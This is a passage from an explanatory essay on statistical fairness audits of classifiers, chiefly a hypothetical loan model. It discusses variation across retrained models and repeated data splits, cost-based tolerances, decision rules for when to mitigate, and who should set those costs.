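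The results are good evidence that a gap measured on one model may not recur in the next, but weaker evidence that the benchmarks are fair. Voting and abstaining did not consistently reduce the gaps in the table, and the mortgage gap grew. The COMPAS and mortgage gaps were small from the start because the first column averages over many models. If half the models disadvantage one group by eight points and the other half disadvantage the other group by eight, the average gap is zero, but any model a developer deploys has an eight-point gap. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no individual model that achieves the average.

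Abstention also removes the hardest cases from the comparison. With a simple vote among random forests, almost half the COMPAS defendants would get no prediction, and someone would still have to decide about them. In the older census data, the predictions the simple vote withheld would have been wrong nearly 40% of the time, compared with 8% for those it gave. A full audit would have to cover how decisions are made about the people who get no prediction.

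Retraining cannot explain every large gap in the literature. The tutorial *Fairness-Aware Classification*, which also used records of US defendants, found false positive rates at least 11 points apart for African-American and Caucasian defendants before it adjusted the decision thresholds. Cooper and colleagues report an average gap of 2.1 points between non-white and white defendants, with a standard deviation of 1.8. An unlucky training run is not a convincing explanation for such different results. Differences in the groups, the inputs or the way the researchers calculated error rates seem more likely.

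### Twenty splits of the same rows

Ferrara and colleagues compared their significance test with a fixed cut-off of 0.1 for the difference in selection rates. They randomly split the COMPAS data and the Adult census dataset 20 times each, with two-thirds of the data for training, and trained a new model on each split. The models' overall accuracy hardly changed, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.2 on Adult.

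The fairness verdicts were much less stable. For one small group in COMPAS, the cut-off showed a violation in roughly half the splits, while the test never did. For a larger group, the cut-off verdict again varied between splits, but the test showed a violation every time. For one group in Adult, both verdicts varied with the split. Some groups were so small that some splits put none of their members in the test set.

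The larger group is good evidence for the test, since the conclusion was firm despite the noise. The small COMPAS group is weaker evidence, because a test with too little data to reject will also give the same answer from split to split.

Twenty matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from 20 separate datasets, because every split reuses the same rows. Ferrara and colleagues call their splits "independent", and the computer did make each one separately, but two test sets will share about a third of their records on average, and two training sets about two-thirds. If the dataset happens to contain unusually weak applicants from group B, this will affect all 20 splits.

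A simplified case shows how little the extra splits add. Suppose retraining made no difference, so that each split tested the same classifier on a random third of the data. The gaps from any two splits would have a correlation ρ of about 1/3, and the average gap over K splits would have a variance of

variance of one split × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

The variance of the average gap over 20 splits is 0.37 times the variance for one split. With 20 independent test samples, it would be 0.05 times. The 20 splits are therefore equivalent to about 2.7 independent test samples, and more splits could never bring this above three, because the dataset contains only enough people for three test sets. If the loan auditor's 1,200 people were a third of such a dataset, the average gap over 20 splits would have a standard error of 0.030. Someone who treated the splits as independent would calculate 0.011 and might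 announce a confident verdict that the data do not support. Cross-validation has a related problem, which is why Barrainkua and colleagues count each of its test records as less than one independent record.

Repeated splits are still useful as a check on whether a verdict depends on an accident of the division. A researcher can report this as a count for each rule. The numbers here are invented, but they are roughly what one might expect for a lending method with an average true gap of 0.09:

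| Rule | Fair | Undecided | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.10 | 12 | – | 8 |
| Wald test at 0.05 | 11 | – | 9 |
| Tolerance of 0.10 with a 90% interval | 1 | 18 | 1 |

A count near the middle, such as the 8 in the first row, means that the gap is close to the cut-off, that the test sets are small, or both. It does not mean that there is a 40% chance that the method is unfair, and a majority vote among the splits would be no better. To let readers tell why the count is near the middle, the researcher should also report the range of gaps, the size of the smallest group in each test set and the number of splits in which a rate was undefined. Fixing the number of splits and their seeds in advance prevents anyone from drawing new ones until the count looks better.

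### Should the auditor judge a model or a method?

One could object that most of this is irrelevant to the lender's applicants, because one particular classifier will approve or refuse them, whatever 100 other models would have decided. On this view, the auditor should ignore retraining and test the classifier in use on as many people as possible. The lender could even use an average over hypothetical models as an excuse, admitting that the present classifier has a gap of 0.15 but pointing out that its training method usually produces a smaller one.

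That is right about a classifier the lender has already deployed, but lenders replace their models, and a verdict on this year's model is weak evidence about next year's. Qian and colleagues note that some systems train continuously on new data, so there is no fixed model to certify. The auditor then has to test each new version before release, or judge the training procedure by how often it produces a model that fails.

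Research papers nearly always make claims about methods. If a paper claims that a technique reduces bias, other people will expect it to do so when they train their own models, so a single training run is poor evidence. Qian and colleagues compared models trained with and without one such technique. By choosing one run of each, they could have reported that the technique reduced a measure of bias from 7.8% to 6.1%. Averaged over 16 runs each, the technique increased the measure from 7.4% to 8.7%. They also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only about a third used more than one training run.

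Developers can also use this variation to choose a model with a smaller gap. If the true gaps of retrained loan classifiers average 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the smallest of five will average about 0.055. A lender that trains five equally accurate models and keeps the one with the smallest gap may really be treating its applicants better. But if it chooses the model and measures the gap on the same test sample, some of the apparent improvement will be luck, so it should test the chosen model again on new people. Ganesh and colleagues also show that a developer can deliberately widen or narrow a gap within one pass through the training data by reordering the records, with little effect on overall accuracy.

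Even "the model in use" needs a definition, because the same trained model can make different decisions depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic, keeping the trained models and test records fixed. A common faster setting changed 41 of one language model's 204,204 decisions on one type of graphics processor and 39 on another, and fewer than half of the people affected were the same on both. No verdict changed in their planned tests. When they later weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to just above their cut-off of 0.05.

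Reduced-precision formats, such as the 8-bit one in the earlier census example, changed more verdicts, but mainly doubtful ones. For one language model and two simpler model types, these formats changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence intervals contained the cut-off, and none of the other 43. For a larger language model, they changed 2 of the 5 verdicts whose intervals contained the cut-off, and none of the other 15. An exploratory check with a different decision threshold produced one exception to this pattern. Still, an auditor has most reason to worry about small technical changes when the interval already contains the cut-off.

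Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, not the company, list in advance the configurations the verdict is meant to cover. The report should then give the range of gaps over those configurations and the share of runs that produced each verdict, separately from the confidence interval. The same practice would suit retraining. If the auditor merged the range over 20 trained models with the confidence interval for one of them, readers could not tell whether the lender needs more test data or a more stable training method.

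Cooper and colleagues object to both sides of this dispute, because a small gap, whether for one model or on average, can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. Suppose two lenders each train 100 models, and every model approves 80% of the repayers in both groups. The gap in true positive rates is then zero for every model. The first lender's models all approve the same people. At the second lender, each repayer is approved by 80 of the models and refused by the other 20, which gives a self-consistency of about 0.68. Any rule based on the gap would give both lenders the same verdict, although whether the second lender refuses a creditworthy applicant depends only on which model it keeps.

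It is debatable whether that is unfair. Any lender with limited money has to draw a line somewhere, and decisions about people near the line will always be sensitive to small changes. Consistency can also do harm, since a creditworthy person whom 100 models all refuse is worse off than in a lottery. But an applicant whom half the models would have approved can reasonably complain if the lender presents the refusal as a considered judgement. The lender could send such cases to a human reviewer.

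## Whether a cut-off can be justified by its consequences

Most auditors borrow their cut-off or tolerance, taking four-fifths from a 1970s hiring rule or 0.1 from research convention. Nobody chose either number by working out how much a gap of that size would harm a lender's applicants. An auditor could try to derive the tolerance from that harm and the cost of removing the gap.

### From a gap to people

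If the loan classifier's true gap in true positive rates is 0.09, the lender wrongly refuses 90 more of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants from group B than it would at group A's rate. A tolerance of 0.10 accepts up to 100 of these extra refusals, and a tolerance of 0.05 up to 50. (The sample leaves the figure very uncertain. The ends of the 95% interval correspond to 6 fewer refusals and 186 more.)

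A gap of 0.05 in false positive rates means 50 extra loans for every 1,000 applicants from group B who will not repay. Those loans lose the lender money and may leave the borrowers with debts they can't pay. An auditor who applies one tolerance to the equalized-odds difference treats a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious.

To derive a tolerance, the auditor also needs prices. Suppose the lender sees 1,000 creditworthy applicants from group B each year, a wrongful refusal costs each of them $500 on average, and removing the gap would cost $25,000 a year in extra work and worse predictions. (All three figures are invented.) A gap of g then costs group B g × 1,000 × $500 a year. Removing it is worthwhile if g is above

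25,000 / (1,000 × 500) = 0.05.

This tolerance applies only to this lender. With 10,000 such applicants a year it would be 0.005, and with 250 it would be 0.20, so this kind of calculation can't justify 0.1 for every classifier.

A cut-off based on total harm also gives small groups less protection, because it allows a larger gap when fewer people are affected. A creditworthy person who is wrongly refused is no better off for belonging to a small group. An auditor could reduce this problem by counting applicants at every lender that uses the same model. Instead of adding up harms, the auditor could also limit the extra risk that any one applicant faces, as a tolerance for rates does, but would then need some other reason for choosing the limit.

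A refusal also harms some people more than others. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) points out that rejection can do more harm to qualified applicants from disadvantaged groups, who often have fewer alternatives. If so, refusing every group at the same rate would still harm disadvantaged groups more.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The auditor doesn't know the true gap and can go wrong in two ways. After a false alarm, the lender pays for a repair it didn't need. After a missed disparity, it goes on refusing creditworthy people. Call the costs of these mistakes c_false and c_missed, and let p be the probability that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. Ordering a repair has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false, and leaving the classifier alone has an expected cost of p × c_missed. The repair is the better choice when the first is smaller, which means when

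p > c_false / (c_false + c_missed).

With a flat prior on the gap and the normal approximation, p is about 0.79 for a tolerance of 0.05 and 0.42 for a tolerance of 0.10. The decision then depends on the relative costs:

| Cost of a missed disparity compared with a false alarm | Act if p is above | Tolerance of 0.05 (p = 0.79) | Tolerance of 0.10 (p = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nineteenth as much | 0.95 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
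| The same | 0.50 | Act | Leave alone |
| Three times as much | 0.25 | Act | Act |

Familiar rules for calling a classifier unfair imply how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed disparity. With a flat prior, p is above 0.50 exactly when the observed gap is above the tolerance, so an auditor who uses a fixed cut-off acts as if the two mistakes were equally bad. An auditor who calls a classifier unfair only when a one-sided test is significant at the 0.05 level acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed disparity. Few auditors would defend that ratio if asked.

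The rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses, and a flat prior is a strange choice here because it treats a true gap of 0.80 as being as likely beforehand as a gap of zero. If experience with similar lenders suggests that true gaps are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, p falls from 0.79 to 0.46 for the stricter tolerance and from 0.42 to 0.06 for the looser one. With equal costs, the auditor would then not act in either case. An auditor who uses this rule therefore has to justify the prior as well as the costs.

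A second weakness is that the rule assigns the same cost to every missed disparity, whether the gap is 0.11 or 0.30. If harm instead grows in proportion to the gap, as in the $500 calculation, the auditor should compare the expected gap with the break-even gap. Under a flat prior, the expected gap equals the observed gap of 0.09, so the lender should repair the classifier if the break-even gap is 0.05. This is a better defence of fixed cut-offs than their users usually give, but it supports only a cut-off derived from costs. The decision also depends on the prior, since the more realistic one gives an expected gap of about 0.046, just too small to justify the repair.

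Collecting more data is a third option, but it also carries a loss. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the tolerance is 0.10, leaving the classifier alone has an expected loss of 0.42 times the loss from a mistake. Even data that revealed the true gap exactly would therefore be worth at most that much. The three-way verdict based on a 90% interval roughly corresponds to treating the two mistakes as equally bad and another round of data collection as a twentieth as bad as either.

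*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* uses costs to decide which of its tests an auditor should use, but it takes the tolerance itself as given by the legal, ethical or practical context.

### Four actions instead of a verdict

Fan and Wang go further and replace the verdict with a recommendation. Their method, which they call "Statistical Actionability", recommends one of four actions:

- mitigate, when the evidence is strong and reliable enough to change the system now
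- collect data, when the disparity may be important but the evidence is too thin
- monitor, when there is some concern but not enough to justify a repair or a special data collection
- take no action, when the evidence doesn't support any of these

The recommendation is based on the observed gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds an "actionable threshold", the width of the confidence interval, and the number of actual positives in the smaller group. How much evidence to require depends on the context, including the cost of a repair and whether the lender could reverse it. Two audits with the same observed gap can therefore lead to different actions.

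In simulations, where the true gap is known, they compared their method with simpler rules:

| Rule, from cheapest to most expensive | Average cost | Missed disparities | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang's method | 0.966 | 4.79% | 3.68% |
| Act on the observed gap alone | 1.195 | 16.05% | 37.38% |
| Use only a practical threshold for the gap | 1.395 | 30.08% | 29.36% |
| Mitigate every time | 1.505 | 0.46% | 99.54% |
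| Use only the confidence interval | 1.624 | 44.83% | 22.70% |

The interval rule raised fewer false alarms than the practical threshold but had a higher total loss, because Fan and Wang gave missed disparities more weight than false alarms. They do not give the weights in the main text.

The paper's own method had the lowest average cost, but by a smaller margin than its error rates suggest. Compared with acting on the gap alone, it produced nine-tenths fewer false alarms and over two-thirds fewer missed disparities, yet its average cost was only 19.2% lower. Presumably much of the remaining cost comes from collecting data and monitoring, which the simpler rules seldom or never recommend. A method can keep both error rates low by postponing decisions on the hard cases. The fourth row also looks odd, because a rule that always mitigates can't miss a disparity, so the paper's error rates may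 not mean quite what their labels suggest.

Fan and Wang then calibrated the method in one simulated setting and tested it in five others against an "oracle", a reference rule tuned to each setting. In four settings, including one with very unequal groups and one with noisy models, the calibrated method's loss was at most 2% higher than the oracle's. It failed when real bias was rare, with a loss of 0.637, compared with 0.413 for the oracle and 0.527 for the same method before calibration. Acting on the gap alone still produced a higher loss in that setting.

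Fan and Wang explain that the calibrated method waits too long when bias is rare because evidence of it builds up slowly. This explanation is not fully convincing. An auditor should normally demand more evidence before acting if few classifiers are biased, so I would expect a rule calibrated where bias is more common to act too soon. Whatever the cause, the failure matters in practice because an auditor usually doesn't know how common real bias is. For rare but serious disparities, Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from other sources, sampling more people from the affected group, or acting as a precaution before the usual evidence is available.

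They also applied the method to 38 audits of standard benchmark datasets. Acting on the gap alone would have meant mitigation in 32. The calibrated method recommended mitigation in only 8 of those, and moved 20 to "collect data" and 4 to "monitor". The simpler rule called for no action in the other six audits, and the calibrated method moved two of them to "monitor". Nobody knows the right action in these audits, so the results show how much the recommendations changed, but not whether they improved. More than half the audits ended in "collect data", so the method's practical effect would depend heavily on whether anyone collected the data.

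The method still depends on an "actionable threshold", which is another name for a tolerance, and on assumptions about how much harm each mistake does. Fan and Wang accept that the practical importance of a disparity, the relative harm of the two mistakes and the standard of evidence all depend on the deployment. Someone still has to choose a number, but their method makes the choice visible and open to argument. This is useful when a lender and a critic disagree, because they can find out whether they dispute the size of the gap, the harm of a refusal or the cost of a repair.

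### The accuracy lost at each permitted gap

Part of the cost of a repair is lost accuracy, and theory can say how much at a minimum. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the most accurate classifier possible for any permitted gap. Without a limit, this classifier predicts "positive" for everyone whose probability of being an actual positive is above one half. To limit the gap in true positive rates, it lowers the decision threshold for the worse-treated group and raises it for the other. The thresholds are

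p₀ / (2p₀ + t) for the worse-treated group and p₁ / (2p₁ − t) for the other,

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the whole population that are actual positives in each group. The number t is the smallest adjustment that brings the gap within the limit. If p₀ is 0.12 and p₁ is 0.49, as in their simulated data, a t of 0.05 gives thresholds of 0.41 and 0.53. The group with fewer actual positives gets the larger change.

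They calculated the best possible accuracy for these data at several permitted gaps. The last column converts the loss into people:

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Best possible accuracy | Extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 75.7% | – |
| 0.20 | 75.3% | 4 |
| 0.10 | 74.5% | 8 |
| 0 | 73.1% | 14 |

Each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by more than the one before. Zeng and colleagues proved that the trade-off curve always bends this way or is straight when the measure of the gap has a certain linear form. Such measures include differences in selection rates and in true or false positive rates.

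That gives some support to a tolerance above zero, since removing the last part of the gap often adds the most mistakes. Actual positives in the smaller group are 12% of the simulated population. If that is the worse-treated group, closing the final 0.10 helps at most 12 of them per 1,000 decisions and causes 14 more mistakes overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Zeng and colleagues allow for this by replacing one half with a ratio that reflects how harmful each kind is, much as in the auditor's rule for acting. But the curve doesn't show which gap to permit, and they call choosing it "a core challenge".

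Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied several policy settings in which models help allocate scarce benefits, and concluded that reducing disparities may lower accuracy only slightly in practice. Where that is true, a lender has little excuse for a large gap, so the case for a strict tolerance is strong.

Accuracy is also a poor stand-in for what people care about. In an example using German credit data, Gupta and colleagues replaced accuracy with the lender's expected profit, and the gap in rates with the borrowers' welfare. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit when they aimed to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, but less than 75% when they required equal welfare in both groups. They conclude that people should look at the available trade-offs before setting a limit.

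A policymaker could even do without a limit and weigh disparity against a policy's benefits. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and be arrested. In Santa Clara County, California, Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides cost more. In a simulation with a budget of $80,000, a policy that maximized court appearances spent $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The paper's method subtracts a penalty proportional to such differences from a policy's benefits, then finds the policy with the highest total. A slightly larger difference lowers the total slightly, with no sudden change from "fair" to "unfair".

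*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a theoretical reason to prefer this approach. It proves that, for some natural families of preferences, designing policies to meet common fairness criteria almost always produces a policy that everyone with preferences in that family would reject in favour of another feasible one. This is a strong objection to using such criteria to design a policy, but a weaker one to a cut-off that only prompts an investigation, because investigators can consider the alternatives.

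Yet someone also has to choose a price or a limit on lost accuracy. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) lets healthcare providers, public health officials and patient groups each pursue their own measure of fairness, as long as accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points. That limit needs a justification just as the auditor's cut-off of 0.1 does.

### Who should set the costs

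The lender knows best how much a repair would cost and how much it would reduce accuracy. It also knows its own market, which matters because the right costs for a mortgage lender may be wrong for a hospital. But a lender that sets c_missed for its own audit has a reason to set it low, because it pays for false alarms while most of the harm from a missed disparity falls on group B. The interest it loses by refusing people who would have repaid weakens that incentive but does not remove it.

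A regulator can count harms that don't appear in the lender's accounts and set the same ratio of costs for every lender. But it may know little about what repairs cost, and its priorities can change with the government, as happened with the recent American reversal on disparate impact.

The people affected by a refusal know most about what it does to someone. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to judge a model that rated applicants' credit. The participants chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how far the model could depart from perfect fairness. Their limits were mostly below 6%, whereas experts usually allow 10% or 20%. For equalized odds between foreign workers and others, the average limit was 3.2%. Participants accepted less unfairness when they saw more harm in an unfair result.

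If the loan auditor took 0.032 as the tolerance for the gap in true positive rates, p would be about 0.88 under a flat prior. The auditor should then act unless a false alarm was more than seven times as bad as a missed disparity. However, 26 people are too few to set a tolerance for everyone else, and they didn't agree with one another. Luo and colleagues also asked for the largest acceptable departure from perfect fairness, which is a different question from how to weigh a wrongful refusal against the cost of a repair.

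Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans about a trade-off in a hypothetical town where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. Most would accept fewer court appearances overall to give Black residents more rides to court. The average Democrat and the average Republican both wanted about half the rides to go to Black residents, but opinions within each party varied widely. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports a similar poll of 144 people, in which only 19% chose the policy that minimised incarceration overall. The paper treats such preferences as "but one input" into policy.

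Combining the answers is harder than collecting them. Luo and colleagues consider using the most common answer, negotiating an agreement, or searching for a model that satisfies everyone as far as possible. Negotiation can end in deadlock and is impractical with many people. The most common answer may reproduce the majority's prejudices. In the loan example, group B is only a sixth of the sample, so a vote among applicants would mostly reflect the gap group A finds acceptable for group B.

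Lenders, applicants and the regulator should not set the tolerance alone, but the regulator has the best claim to the final decision because it neither pays for the repair nor risks being refused a loan. It could require lenders to document what a repair would cost and ask applicants how much harm a wrongful refusal does, giving extra weight to the smaller group's answers. If the regulator published the tolerance and the estimates behind it before the audit, lenders and applicants could challenge them without knowing which verdict they would produce.
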